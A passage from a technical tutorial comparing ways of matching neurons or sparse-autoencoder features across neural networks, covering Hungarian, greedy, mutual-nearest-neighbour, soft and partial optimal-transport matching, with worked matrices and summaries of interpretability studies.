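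Paulo and Belrose show some forced pairs from two SAEs of about 32,000 features on the small language model Pythia 160M. In one pair, with alignment 0.10, the first feature is active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the second is active on short strings of characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. In another pair, with alignment 0.75, both features are about percent signs. The low-alignment examples are not typical, because Paulo and Belrose picked pairs in which the first feature had a good explanation and the second a poor one.

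An assigned pair should therefore count as a match only if its similarity passes a threshold. Some SAE studies, including Paulo and Belrose and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), also count a feature as shared only if its encoder vector and its decoder vector lead to the same partner.

Forced pairs also affect the mean matched similarity, because no threshold removes them. *PhysSAE*, which averages over all assigned pairs, gives a mean of about 0.35 as its example of low consistency between seeds. The mean could be that low even if a third of the features recurred almost exactly, provided the rest were in forced pairs with similarities near zero.

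### Computing cost

Most researchers don't write the algorithm themselves. The scientific Python library SciPy has a function for the assignment problem, and its documentation describes the method as a modified Jonker–Volgenant algorithm. This close relative of the Hungarian algorithm also uses dual variables for the rows and columns, and it reaches the same best total. The function minimises by default, so on the running matrix, someone who forgot to set the option to maximise would get a total of 0.55 instead of 2.90.

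Goldberg and Kennedy (1995) give the time bound for the Hungarian method as n(m + n log n), up to a constant factor, where n is the number of units and m is the number of entries that the algorithm may use. A full matrix has n² entries, so the bound grows as n³. Common SAE sizes are 16,384 and 131,072 features, usually written as 16K and 131K:

| | 16,384 features | 131,072 features |
| --- | --- | --- |
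| Entries in the matrix | 268 million | 17.2 billion |
| Memory at 4 bytes per entry | 1.1 GB | 69 GB |
| n³ | 4.4 × 10^12 | 2.3 × 10^15 |
| Time at a billion steps per second | 73 minutes | 26 days |

An SAE with eight times as many features needs 64 times the memory and up to 512 times the time. The last row is a rough guide because it assumes a speed and uses the worst case, n³. The algorithm changes its dual variables only where units compete for partners, so real runs can be much faster. Paulo and Belrose used it on SAEs with 131K features but give no run times. In another experiment, they ran it on all 36 pairs of nine SAEs.

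Best match with reuse needs only the similarities, which take about n²d multiplications for decoder vectors of length d. For 16,384 features on GPT-2 small, where d is 768, that is about 21 times fewer steps than n³. Graphics processors also do this matrix multiplication very quickly, while the Hungarian algorithm builds its chains one after another. Gerasimov and colleagues had 96 SAEs of this size and compared each reference SAE with the 95 others. They chose the many-to-one rule partly because it needs much less computation, then checked it against the Hungarian algorithm. Of the features matched by either method, 97.8% were matched by both.

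The most useful way to reduce memory and computation for one-to-one matching at 131K features is to drop most of the matrix. If the algorithm keeps only the 50 most similar partners of each feature, m falls from 17.2 billion to 6.6 million. The entries and their column labels then fit in about 52 MB, and Goldberg and Kennedy's bound falls by a factor of roughly 2,000. Some features may get no partner because all 50 of their candidates are matched to other features. This matters little in a study of shared features, because those features would mostly have been in forced pairs.

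Keeping exactly the entries that reach the threshold is better still, because it gives the same answer as setting the rest to zero. It can also break the matrix into blocks that can be solved separately. In the running matrix, no entry between the upper half (a1, a2, b1, b2) and the lower half exceeds 0.25, so any higher threshold leaves two problems with at most two units on each side. A matrix of SAE features probably splits up well at 0.7, because Lim and colleagues found few near-duplicates within an SAE, so each feature should have few partners above the threshold.

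The auction algorithm suits graphics processors better because many units can bid at once. Each unpaired unit of A bids for the unit of B that is worth most to it after subtracting the current price. It raises that price by the difference in worth between its best and second-best choices, plus a small amount ε, and replaces any unit previously paired there. With ε = 0.01 on the running matrix, a1 bids first and raises the price of b1 to 0.11. To a2, b1 is then worth 0.74 and b2 only 0.30, so a2 takes b1 and raises its price to 0.56. To a1, b1 is now worth 0.34 and b2 0.80, so a1 moves to b2. At the end, every unit of A has a match worth within ε of its best choice at the final prices, so by the ceiling argument above the mean matched similarity is within ε of the optimum.

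The auction still needs the similarities in memory. *Cluster with Auctions for Vector Search* (2026), which uses an auction to sort database entries into clusters, identifies the score matrix as its main memory bottleneck. It also uses a candidate list to reduce memory, usually keeping 5 to 10% of the clusters for each entry. For two SAEs with 131K features each, keeping 5% would mean storing about 860 million similarities, or 3.4 GB, plus the labels that identify the candidates.

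In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) give up exact one-to-one pairs and instead add a penalty that favours spreading each feature's weight over many partners. They solve this with Sinkhorn iteration, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of the table of weights until both have the required sums. It runs fast because each step is simple arithmetic on the whole table, but every feature ends up with some weight on every partner, and the full table has to fit in memory.

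## Greedy pairing and mutual nearest neighbours

The Hungarian algorithm breaks up the most similar pair in a matrix if that raises the total. Greedy one-to-one pairing never does. It has three steps:

1. Pair the two units with the largest similarity in the matrix.
2. Delete their row and their column.
3. Repeat until one network has no units left.

The largest entry in the example matrix is 0.90, so greedy pairing matches a1 with b1. The largest entry outside that row and column is 0.70, so it matches a3 with b3. Only a2, a4, b2 and b4 remain. The largest of their four entries is 0.30, which pairs a2 with b2 and leaves a4 with b4 at 0.05. The total similarity is 1.95 and the mean is 0.4875, compared with 2.90 and 0.725 for the optimal assignment. At a threshold of 0.5, greedy pairing matches two of the four units and the optimal assignment matches all four.

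Greedy pairing is attractive because it is fast. A program can sort all the entries once and go down the list, skipping any entry whose row or column is already matched. For two SAEs with 16,384 features each, the sort takes about 7.5 billion comparisons, against a worst case of 4.4 × 10^12 steps for the Hungarian algorithm. If a study needs only pairs above 0.7, the program can sort just those entries.

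A paper that reports a "one-to-one matching" may have used greedy pairing or the Hungarian algorithm. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) matches SAE features across two language models by greedy pairing, repeatedly taking the most correlated pair still available. It calls the result a bijective matching, but the total correlation may be lower than the Hungarian algorithm would give.

The result of greedy pairing can depend on how ties are broken. The procedure in *On the Complexity of Weighted Greedy Matchings* (2016) does not specify which of several equal entries to take first. For a matrix with rows (0.90, 0.90) and (0.90, 0.10), taking the top-left entry first gives a total of 1.00, and taking the top-right entry first gives 1.80. Exact ties are rare among measured correlations, but two exact copies of a unit produce them.

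### Keeping only pairs that choose each other

We find the mutual nearest neighbours by running best match with reuse in both directions and keeping only the pairs that appear both times.

In the example matrix, those are a1–b1 and a3–b3. Their mean similarity is 0.80, higher than under any other rule, but the average covers only half of the units.

Mutual nearest-neighbour matching doesn't force units into pairs, and it limits the effect of hubs. A hub in B may be the best match of fifty units in A, but it has only one best match of its own, so it can be in at most one mutual pair. The units in a mutual pair aren't necessarily similar, though. The largest entry in a similarity matrix always gives a mutual pair, even if it is only 0.05, so the method still needs a similarity threshold or a comparison with chance.

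Computer vision used the rule well before anyone applied it to units. In *Best-Buddies Similarity*, Oron, Dekel and colleagues (2016) used it to find a small patch of one image inside another. They turned the patch and each candidate region into sets of points and scored a region by the number of mutual pairs divided by the size of the smaller set. The score depends on which point is nearest, not on how near it is, and background points with no counterpart stay unpaired. In one illustration, they drew two sets of points, each containing a "foreground" from a shared distribution and a "background" of its own. Foreground points made up 95% of the points in mutual pairs in one set and 60% in the other, where the foreground and background overlapped.

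They also derived the probability that two points on a line are mutual nearest neighbours. It is highest when both sets of points come from the same distribution and drops sharply as the distributions move apart. *Rosetta Neurons* cites an earlier version of this work to support the view that the rule discards noisy matches.

Many mutual pairs are evidence that two sets of units are distributed alike, but they don't establish that particular units correspond. The points in the derivation are independent draws, so no point in one set has a true counterpart in the other, yet many mutual pairs still form. Oron and colleagues note that the pairs need not be semantically correct. To show that a particular unit of A corresponds to a particular unit of B, a researcher needs the pair's similarity and a comparison with chance.

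### Every mutual pair is a greedy pair

Suppose a and b are mutual nearest neighbours and there are no ties, so s(a, b) is the largest entry in row a and in column b.

1. Greedy pairing stops only when one network has no units left, so at some point it takes a or b.
2. Just before it first takes either of them, both are still available, and so is the entry s(a, b).
3. The pair it takes next includes a or b, so the similarity of that pair lies in row a or column b. It is also the largest entry left in the whole matrix.
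4. The largest entry in row a and column b is s(a, b), so the pair is a–b.

Conversely, each pair that greedy pairing takes is a mutual pair among the units still unpaired. So we can get the same result by repeatedly finding all the mutual pairs and removing them. On the example matrix, the first round gives a1–b1 and a3–b3, the second gives a2–b2, and the third gives a4–b4. *Simple Distributed Weighted Matchings* uses this to let many computers work at once. Each unit sends a request to its most similar remaining partner, and two units pair up when each has requested the other.

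The optimal assignment need not contain any mutual pair, and in the example it contains neither of the two. But there is a limit on which pairs it can break. Suppose that a and b are a mutual pair, and that the optimal assignment instead pairs a with b′ and a′ with b. Swapping partners can't raise the total, so

s(a, b′) + s(a′, b) ≥ s(a, b) + s(a′, b′).

If no similarity is negative, the optimal assignment can separate a and b only if the similarities of their two replacement pairs add up to at least s(a, b). This holds for a1 and b1, whose replacement pairs total 0.80 + 0.85 = 1.65, against 0.90 for the pair itself. But if a and b have a similarity of 0.90 and every other candidate for either unit is below 0.45, the optimal assignment keeps them together. All the rules therefore select a strong pair with no close rivals, but they can give different matches when several units are similar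 to the same partner.

### Greedy pairing reaches at least half the optimal total

Assume again that no similarity is negative. We can compare the two totals by assigning each optimal pair to the greedy pair that ruled it out:

1. Take any pair a–b in the optimal assignment. Either greedy pairing chose it too, or greedy pairing deleted it by choosing some other pair that contains a or b.
2. At the moment of deletion, a–b was still available. Greedy pairing takes the largest entry available, so the pair it chose is at least as similar as a–b.
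3. A greedy pair has two units, and each belongs to at most one optimal pair. So a greedy pair can delete at most two optimal pairs. (*Greediness is not always a vice* (2024) uses the same count.)
4. The optimal total is therefore at most twice the greedy total.

In the example, the greedy total is 1.95, above the bound of half the optimal total, 1.45. The bound can't be improved. With rows (0.90, 0.89) and (0.89, 0), greedy pairing gets 0.90 and the optimum is 1.78. The bound fails if similarities can be negative. For example, with rows (0.50, 0.40) and (0.40, −0.50), greedy pairing gets 0 and the optimum is 0.80.

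*Truthful Mechanisms for Matching and Clustering in an Ordinal World* (2016) shows that the first half of the greedy pairs is enough to reach half the optimum, so the guarantee would hold even if the later pairs were all zero. In the example, the first half is the pairs at 0.90 and 0.70, which add up to 1.60.

### The order of the match rates

Fix a threshold, and for each rule divide the number of matched units of A by the number of units in A. The match rates then always come in this order, from lowest to highest:

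1. mutual nearest neighbours
2. greedy one-to-one pairing
3. the largest possible one-to-one matching (the maximum-cardinality matching of the previous section)
4. best match with reuse

Greedy pairing contains every mutual pair, so it has at least as many pairs above the threshold as mutual nearest neighbours does. The greedy pairs above the threshold use no unit twice, so they can't outnumber the largest set of above-threshold pairs that uses no unit twice. Best match with reuse has the highest rate because no rule can give a unit of A a better partner than its row maximum.

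The greedy rate is at least half of the largest one-to-one rate, because the argument about deleted pairs works for counts as well as totals. The gap between the one-to-one rate and the rate with reuse has no such limit, and neither does the gap between the mutual and greedy rates. For example, the 100 comma units of A that share one partner in B have a match rate of 100% with reuse and 1% without. The mutual and greedy rates differ in a chain where the similarities are 0.95 for a1–b1, 0.94 for a2–b1, 0.93 for a2–b2, 0.92 for a3–b2 and 0.91 for a3–b3, and low everywhere else. Greedy pairing finds three pairs above 0.90, but only a1–b1 is mutual, because the best match of a2 is b1 and the best match of a3 is b2. A longer chain makes the gap as wide as we like.

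The Hungarian algorithm's match rate can't exceed the largest one-to-one rate, but it may be above or below the greedy and mutual rates. On the C and D matrix from the previous section, it finds no matches at a threshold of 0.70, while mutual and greedy pairing both find the 0.90 pair. On the running matrix at a threshold of 0.5, it finds twice as many matches as they do.

| Rule | Pairs | Mean similarity | Matched at 0.5 | Matched at 0.65 | Matched at 0.7 |
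| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | a1–b1, a3–b3 | 0.80 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Greedy one-to-one | a1–b1, a2–b2, a3–b3, a4–b4 | 0.4875 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Optimal one-to-one (Hungarian) | a1–b2, a2–b1, a3–b4, a4–b3 | 0.725 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Largest one-to-one matching | depends on the threshold | – | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Best match with reuse, A to B | a1–b1, a2–b1, a3–b3, a4–b3 | 0.775 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
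| Best match with reuse, B to A | b1–a1, b2–a1, b3–a3, b4–a3 | 0.75 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Soft matching gives the same pairs as the Hungarian algorithm here, because both networks have four units.

### Rosetta Neurons in vision models, 2023

The best-known use of mutual matching on units is *Rosetta Neurons*, which looked for units that recur across eight vision models. Three were generators, which produce images, and five were recognisers, trained in different ways to extract information from images. A generator can't take a photograph as input, so the study fed a recogniser 1,600 images that the generator had produced. It then correlated every unit of the generator with every unit of the recogniser across all positions in all the images.

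The study kept a pair if each unit was among the other's five nearest neighbours. This is looser than requiring each unit to be the other's single nearest neighbour, and it isn't one-to-one, since a unit can be in up to five pairs. (Read literally, the paper's formula selects the five least correlated units, which must be a slip.) To find units common to several models, the study kept a generator unit only if it had such a partner in every recogniser.

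Several generator units often had nearly the same activation map, so the study matched the generator with itself and merged units that were each other's neighbours. About 50 concepts typically remained, such as a person's head, a hand, a fish, or the outline of an object.

Most of the evidence that the pairs are real comes from looking at activation maps, where paired units light up in the same places. In the one measured test, the study used the pairs to guide a generator towards reproducing a given photograph, and a standard score of pixel accuracy rose from 13.99 to 15.42. Correlation can still mislead. For example, two paired units were active where a dog's tongue would normally be, in an image where the tongue wasn't visible. The method also failed on diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps.

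### How the number of mutual pairs grows with model size

Dravid and colleagues (2026) updated the method and studied how the number of Rosetta Neurons changes as models grow. They tightened the rule to a single nearest neighbour in each direction, with no similarity threshold. For language they used the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5 families, from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 2 million neurons. For vision they matched three families of recognisers, from 80 million to 5 billion parameters, with one-step diffusion models. Using one-step models avoids the earlier failure.

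Language models from different families split the same text into different tokens, so the researchers kept only the token boundaries that both models share and averaged each neuron's activation over each stretch of text between them. They chose pairs of models of about the same size and ran each pair on about 10 million tokens.

The number of mutual pairs R grew with the average number of neurons x as

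R = c · x^α,

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7 in both language and vision. The fits were close, with R² around 0.99. An α below 1 means that the matched share shrinks. Ten times as many neurons give 3.2 to 5 times as many mutual pairs, so the share falls to between a third and a half of what it was. The same pattern held when the researchers counted only neurons that had a partner in two other families.

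Could the matching rule produce this curve on its own? A bigger network gives every neuron more candidates, so some growth might come from chance. The researchers ran two null tests:

- **Untrained networks.** They applied the same procedure to models with random initial weights, using three seeds. It found few pairs, and the number didn't rise steadily with size.
- **Permuted inputs.** They took the trained models and shuffled the text positions of one model's activations before computing correlations. Every neuron kept its own distribution of activations, but the two models no longer saw the same text at the same position. Roughly 20 to 100 mutual pairs remained at each size, again with no steady growth.

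Chance explains very little of the growth, since even for the smallest networks, 100 pairs among 40,000 neurons is 0.25%. This is far fewer pairs than a table of independent random numbers would give, probably because a few hubs collect most of the accidental best matches.

The researchers explain the exponent by a limit on how many features can have a neuron to themselves. Let s be the variance in a neuron that comes from its main feature, divided by the variance from everything else. Two neurons in different networks that share a main feature, and otherwise mix unrelated things, have a correlation of

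1 / √((1 + 1/s)(1 + 1/s′)),

which is 0.5 if s and s′ are both 1, and 0.8 if both are 4. They assume that the importance of the r-th most important feature falls off as r^(−β), that the benefit of making a feature cleaner is proportional to log(1 + s), and that the total of s across features can't exceed a multiple of the number of neurons N. The best allocation makes important features very clean and leaves the rest mixed, and the number of features above any fixed s grows as N^(1/β). Simulated networks built this way gave exponents within about 0.05 of 1/β under the same matching rule.

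An observed exponent between 0.5 and 0.7 corresponds to a β between about 2 and 1.4. But β is assumed in the model, not measured separately, so the agreement shows only that the explanation is possible. One vision family, DINOv3, had no clear trend. Its training keeps intermediate activations close to earlier statistics, which the researchers suggest may change how its neurons divide up the features.

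The mutual-nearest-neighbour rule itself could also explain the shrinking share. If larger networks have more near-duplicate neurons, more neurons will have a good counterpart but go unpaired because a near-duplicate matches it slightly better. Gurnee and colleagues' 105 neurons for the beginning of a text could form anywhere from one mutual pair to 105, depending on small differences between their correlations. Dravid and colleagues repeated the analysis with larger k on one series of language models and one of vision models, counting a pair if each neuron was among the other's k nearest. They found more pairs, but the exponents stayed in a narrow range below 1. Small groups of duplicates are therefore an unlikely explanation, though groups much larger than k could still matter.

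The set of pairs also depends on the inputs. For two recognisers, images from a diffusion model gave about 93% as many pairs as real photographs, but the overlap between the two sets was only about 0.8.

The pairs that survive seem unusually clean. The researchers used the activations of one JavaScript neuron from Pythia-6.9B, which had a mutual partner in OPT, to pick JavaScript functions out of code in six languages. It scored 0.98 out of 1. A JavaScript neuron from the same layer with no mutual partner scored 0.09, but the comparison covers only one neuron of each kind.

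### What the mutual rule discards

A unit without a mutual partner may still have an excellent counterpart. Suppose networks E and F both have two comma detectors that differ slightly:

| | f1 | f2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e1 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| e2 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

e1 most naturally corresponds to f1 and e2 to f2, and both greedy pairing and the Hungarian algorithm return those pairs. The mutual nearest neighbour rule keeps only e1–f1. It discards e2–f2, which has a similarity of 0.85, because e2 is slightly more similar to f1.

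Near-duplicates can do this on a large scale. If A and B have learned exactly the same things, but each network has four near-copies of every unit, the matrix contains 4 × 4 blocks of high similarities. Each block has at least one mutual pair, its largest entry, and at most four. So the mutual match rate could be anywhere between 25% and 100%, while greedy pairing would match every unit.

Adding one unit can also lower the match rate. Suppose network B of the running example gains a fifth unit, b5, with a similarity of 0.95 to a1, 0.75 to a3 and 0.10 to the other units of A. Both a1 and a3 now have b5 as their best match, so a1–b1 and a3–b3 are no longer mutual, and the only mutual pair is a1–b5. The match rate at 0.7 falls from 50% to 25%. With greedy pairing the rate rises instead, because a1 takes b5, which frees b1 for a2, and three of the four units of A now have a match.

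The mutual rate is only a lower bound on the greedy one-to-one rate, so a low mutual rate doesn't show that few features have a unique match. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, compared SAEs trained on the same language model from different seeds. They defined a one-way rate (best match with reuse), a mutual rate and a greedy one-to-one rate on the same decoder vectors, and chose the mutual rate as their main result because it is the most conservative. At a cosine of 0.7 it was between 1.1% and 3.9%, and they conclude that fewer than 4% of features have a unique match under another seed. The greedy rate, which counts unique matches in that sense, can be much higher.

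A larger k recovers some of the lost pairs, but it can also admit weak pairs and lets pairs overlap. With k = 2 on the running matrix, the rule returns seven pairs. Six are all the entries above 0.5, including a2–b1 and a1–b2. The seventh is a2–b2, at 0.30, which qualifies only because neither a2 nor b2 has a better second choice. Because the pairs overlap, counting them no longer gives the number of matched units. Merging near-duplicates within each network before matching avoids both problems, but the researcher then has to decide how similar two units must be to count as one. *Rosetta Neurons* merged near-duplicates in its generators after matching.

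## Networks of different sizes and soft matching

A permutation matrix has exactly one 1 in each row and each column, so it must have as many rows as columns. If A has 512 units and B has 768, no permutation matrix exists, and the best one-to-one assignment needs a new definition. Unequal sizes are common because two architectures rarely have layers of the same width, and SAEs come in several dictionary sizes. Even two SAEs of the same size can end up with different sizes after a researcher deletes the features that never activate.

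Best match with reuse, greedy pairing and mutual nearest neighbours all work on a rectangular table. The hard part is deciding how the larger network's surplus units should affect the score.

### Rectangular assignment

The simplest repair is to pair every unit of the smaller network, use no partner twice, and leave out whatever remains of the larger network. If A is the smaller network, the score is

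max (1/N_A) Σ_a s(a, π(a)),

where π gives each unit of A a different unit of B. The Hungarian algorithm can solve this if we add rows of zeros until the table is square.

Suppose network A of the running example loses a2 and a4:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| a3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Rectangular assignment pairs a1 with b1 and a3 with b3, for a mean of 0.80, and leaves b2 and b4 unmatched. In the full matrix, the optimal assignment gave a1 and a3 a mean of 0.70. Their mean is higher here only because the assignment no longer has to match the other a units.

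Adding units to B can never lower this score, because the old pairing is still available. The same is true of best match with reuse. A wide network therefore has an advantage under both rules, and Khosla and Williams show how misleading this can be. Their example has three networks:

- X has three units.
- Y has three units that have nothing in common with those of X.
- Z has six units, which are copies of the units of X and Y.

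Under best match with reuse, X and Y have a similarity of 0 to each other, but each has a similarity of 1 to Z. Rectangular assignment gives the same three scores. Someone who saw only the two scores of 1 might well conclude that X and Y are alike.

The problem appears in the reverse direction, from Z to X, where three of Z's units have a perfect match and three have none, so best match with reuse gives 0.5.

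### Soft matching

Soft matching builds the surplus units into the score. Each network has a total weight of 1, which its units share equally. Let P_ab be the amount of weight that goes from a to b. The amounts can't be negative, and they must satisfy

Σ_b P_ab = 1/N_A for every unit a, and Σ_a P_ab = 1/N_B for every unit b.

The score is the highest value of Σ_a Σ_b P_ab s(a, b) that these constraints allow.

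Khosla and Williams describe soft matching as a shipping problem. Each unit of network A is a warehouse holding 1/N_A of the goods, and each unit of network B is a warehouse that must receive exactly 1/N_B. A sender may split its stock among several receivers, and shipping costs more between less similar units. Finding the cheapest way to ship the goods is an optimal transport problem.

In the two-by-four table above, a1 and a3 each have weight 1/2, and each unit of B must receive 1/4. So a1 splits its weight equally between b1 and b2, and a3 splits its weight equally between b3 and b4. The score is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.60)/4 = 0.75.

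If B also loses b4, the sizes no longer divide evenly. Each unit of B must now receive 1/3:

| Weight sent | b1 | b2 | b3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| a3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

After filling b1, a1 has only 1/6 left for b2, so a3 has to supply the rest, even though its similarity to b2 is 0.25. The score is about 0.71, compared with 0.80 for rectangular assignment. Soft matching therefore still has forced pairs, though here only a sixth of the weight is in a forced pair.

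In the X, Y, Z example, each unit of X has weight 1/3, but its copy in Z can receive only 1/6. The other half of the unit's weight has to go to copies of Y's units, where the similarity is 0, so the score is 0.5 in both directions.

When the two networks have the same number of units, splitting a unit among several partners can't beat the best permutation (see the section on the Hungarian algorithm), so soft matching gives the same mean matched similarity as the optimal one-to-one assignment. When the sizes differ, there is always a best plan with at most N_A + N_B − 1 non-zero entries, so most units have only a few partners. For two networks of n units, an efficient solver takes a number of steps proportional to n³ log n.

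Whether 0.5 is a fairer score than 1 depends on the question. If we want to know whether Z contains all of X's units, it does, and 1 is right. Soft matching measures whether each kind of unit makes up the same share of both networks. If Z consisted of two copies of each unit of X, the soft matching score would be 1. If it had one copy of the first unit, one of the second and four of the third, the score would fall to 2/3, although both networks would contain the same kinds of units. A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because two networks whose units all match at 0.5 would get it too.

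### Symmetry and the triangle inequality

A score is symmetric if comparing network A with network B gives the same number as comparing B with A. Researchers who want to treat networks as points in a space, for example to cluster them, also want distances that obey the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from A to B is at most the distance from A to C plus the distance from C to B.

Khosla and Williams turn soft matching into a distance by replacing the similarity between two units with the squared distance between their activation lists, minimising the total instead of maximising it, and taking the square root of the result. The same plan P solves both problems. For activation lists with norm 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2s(a, b), and the constant 2 adds the same amount to the total for every allowed plan.

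In the X, Y, Z example, the soft matching distance is √(2 − 2 × 0.5) = 1 from X to Z and from Z to Y, and √2 ≈ 1.41 from X to Y. The triangle inequality holds, since 1.41 is less than 1 + 1. A distance built the same way from best match with reuse is 0 from X to Z, 1 from Z to Y, and 1.41 from X to Y. It violates the triangle inequality, since 1.41 is greater than 0 + 1.

| Rule | Symmetric? | Distance obeys the triangle inequality? |
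| --- | --- | --- |
| Best match with reuse | No | No |
| Rectangular assignment | Only if we always average over the smaller network | No |
| One-to-one assignment, equal sizes | Yes | Yes |
| Soft matching | Yes | Yes |

Some later studies use the name "soft matching" for a different statistic, the correlation between each unit and a blend of its partners' activations weighted by P. In the X, Y, Z example, if a unit of X sends half its weight to its copy and half to one unrelated unit, its correlation with the blend is 1/√2, or 0.71. The average from Z to X is still 0.5, so the statistic is no longer symmetric.

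Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, used this version on 35 vision models of different sizes. They tested how well each similarity measure separates families of models with the same kind of architecture and training. Their score is the difference between the average similarity within families and across families, divided by the typical spread of the similarities. Soft matching scored 3.59, and representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between inputs and doesn't pair units, scored 3.95. The relative gap was wider on a second measure of separation, where soft matching scored 0.30 and representational similarity analysis scored 0.56.

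The wide-network problem also arises when matching layers. In *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, Shah and Khosla (2025) warn that if each layer is matched to its most similar layer in another network, a wide layer may look similar to all of them. They apply soft matching twice, first to the units of every pair of layers and then to the layers themselves, so a layer can split its weight among several layers of a deeper network.

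On six pairs of language models, the average correlation between units and their blends was 0.38 to 0.56, 0.01 to 0.05 higher than when each layer was matched to a partner independently. But a control with shuffled layer weights also did better than independent matching on four of the six pairs, so some of the gain probably comes from blending several layers rather than from finding the right ones.

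### Leaving some weight unmatched

Soft matching has to place all the weight, so noisy units, or units that only one network has, end up in forced pairs. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, relax the constraints to

Σ_b P_ab ≤ 1/N_A, Σ_a P_ab ≤ 1/N_B, and Σ_a Σ_b P_ab = m,

where m is the share of the weight to match, between 0 and 1. A standard solver can handle this if the researcher adds a dummy unit to each side to collect the unmatched weight.

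On the running four-by-four matrix, the best plans are:

| m | Pairs | Total similarity | Mean over the pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/4 | a1–b1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1/2 | a1–b2, a2–b1 | 1.65 | 0.825 |
| 3/4 | a1–b2, a2–b1, a3–b3 | 2.35 | 0.783 |
| 1 | a1–b2, a2–b1, a3–b4, a4–b3 | 2.90 | 0.725 |

The plan at m = 1/4 contains only the pair a1–b1, and the plan at m = 1/2 leaves that pair out, so increasing m can change existing pairs as well as add new ones. The mean rises as m falls, so a partial score means little unless the study also reports m.

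Kapoor and colleagues choose m by looking for a bend in the cost curve:

1. Solve the problem for evenly spaced values of m.
2. Record the total cost of each plan, which is the sum of weight times dissimilarity.
3. At each m, measure how sharply the curve bends: the cost one step up, plus the cost one step down, minus twice the cost at m.
4. Choose the m with the sharpest bend.

The cost should rise slowly while good pairs remain and steeply once the plan has to accept bad ones. The running matrix shows how this can fail. With a cost of 1 minus similarity, the four steps add 0.10, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45 (before dividing by the number of units). The added cost grows by 0.15 after the first step and again after the third, so m = 1/4 and m = 3/4 tie. Kapoor and colleagues say that the method typically fails when the cost curve is smooth, and that a common sign of failure is a chosen m near 0 or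 1.

*An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) describes two other kinds of partial transport. In one, only one side may leave weight unmatched, much as in rectangular assignment. The other replaces the fixed share with a penalty on matched weight, so the amount matched depends on the data. In the running matrix, adding pairs one at a time raises the total similarity by 0.90, 0.75, 0.70 and then 0.55. With a penalty of 0.60 per pair, the best plan has three pairs. The researcher still has to choose the penalty, but it is on the same scale as a similarity threshold, so it may be easier to justify than a share.

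To test partial matching, Kapoor and colleagues simulated a network X with 100 units and compared two other networks with it. The first had counterparts of all 100 units plus 60 units of pure noise. The second had 100 units, of which 80 had counterparts in X. The first network scored higher under partial matching (0.715 against 0.645), and the second scored higher under soft matching (0.415 against 0.339). Soft matching's ranking follows from its weights. Even if the counterparts were perfect copies, the first network could score only about 100/160 = 0.625, while the second would score about 0.80.

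Kapoor and colleagues count the first candidate as correct because its extra units are noise. In a trained network, the extra units might represent real features that X lacks. Matching each unit in X to its best counterpart, with reuse allowed, should also rank the first candidate higher, because it has a counterpart for every unit in X.

They interpret m as the fraction of units matched, but this is correct only when the networks are the same size. In another of their simulations, networks of 120 and 190 units shared 100 units. The shared units make up 83% of the first network and 53% of the second, and the shared pairs can hold at most 100/190 of the weight.

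Partial matching also brings back the wide-network problem. In the earlier example with m = 1/2, all the matched weight between X and Z joins identical units, so the distance between them is 0. The distance between Z and Y is also 0, but X and Y are still far apart, which breaks the triangle inequality. The partial distance is symmetric. Kapoor and colleagues note that others have developed partial distances that obey the inequality.

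The researchers also tested matching on real data with known answers, using brain scans of two people looking at the same photographs. The units were voxels, the small cubes of tissue that a scanner measures. The researchers pooled two visual regions in each person, matched the voxels across people, and counted how often a voxel's partner came from the corresponding region. Partial matching beat soft matching on all 15 pairs of regions. The largest gain, from 0.833 to 0.971, came from keeping only 42% of the voxels.

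On 11 of the 15 pairs, however, the bend method kept at least 95% of the voxels, which is close to the warning sign above. The gains on these pairs were mostly around 0.01, and discarding voxels with unreliable responses did better on 8 of them. Partial matching was clearly better on the other four pairs, where it left out at least 24% of the voxels.

The researchers also compared two ResNet-18 image classifiers trained from different seeds. When they removed the units that partial matching left out, the remaining units were about as well aligned as after a much slower procedure that tests the removal of every unit in turn. This is expected for networks of equal size, because partial matching by definition finds the pairs with the highest total similarity. Better evidence comes from images they generated to excite particular units as strongly as possible. The images were nearly identical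 for well-matched units and quite different for poorly matched ones.

### When the units themselves are mixtures

Splitting weight among units doesn't help if the two networks divide the same features among their neurons differently. Suppose A's neurons combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while B's combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. If each neuron mixes its two features equally and the features are uncorrelated, a neuron and its best partner share one feature and have a correlation of 0.5, whether or not a unit can be matched more than once.

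Longon and colleagues tested whether SAEs can undo this. They trained an SAE with 64 features on each of the tiny networks from the section on best match with reuse, then compared networks from different seeds, first by their neurons and then by their SAE features. They used soft matching because they had removed features that never activated, so the two sets could differ in size. They also computed best match with reuse, choosing each unit's partner on one part of the data and measuring the correlation on another so that chance correlations would not inflate the score.

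| Networks compared | Soft matching score with SAE features instead of neurons |
| --- | --- |
| Tiny networks, 8 neurons | Lower |
| Tiny networks, 16 neurons | Much higher |
| Tiny networks, 32 neurons | Much higher, approaching 1 |
| ResNet50, middle layer | Lower |
| ResNet50, deep layer | Higher |
| ViT-B/16, middle layer | Higher |
| ViT-B/16, deep layer | Higher, with a larger gain |

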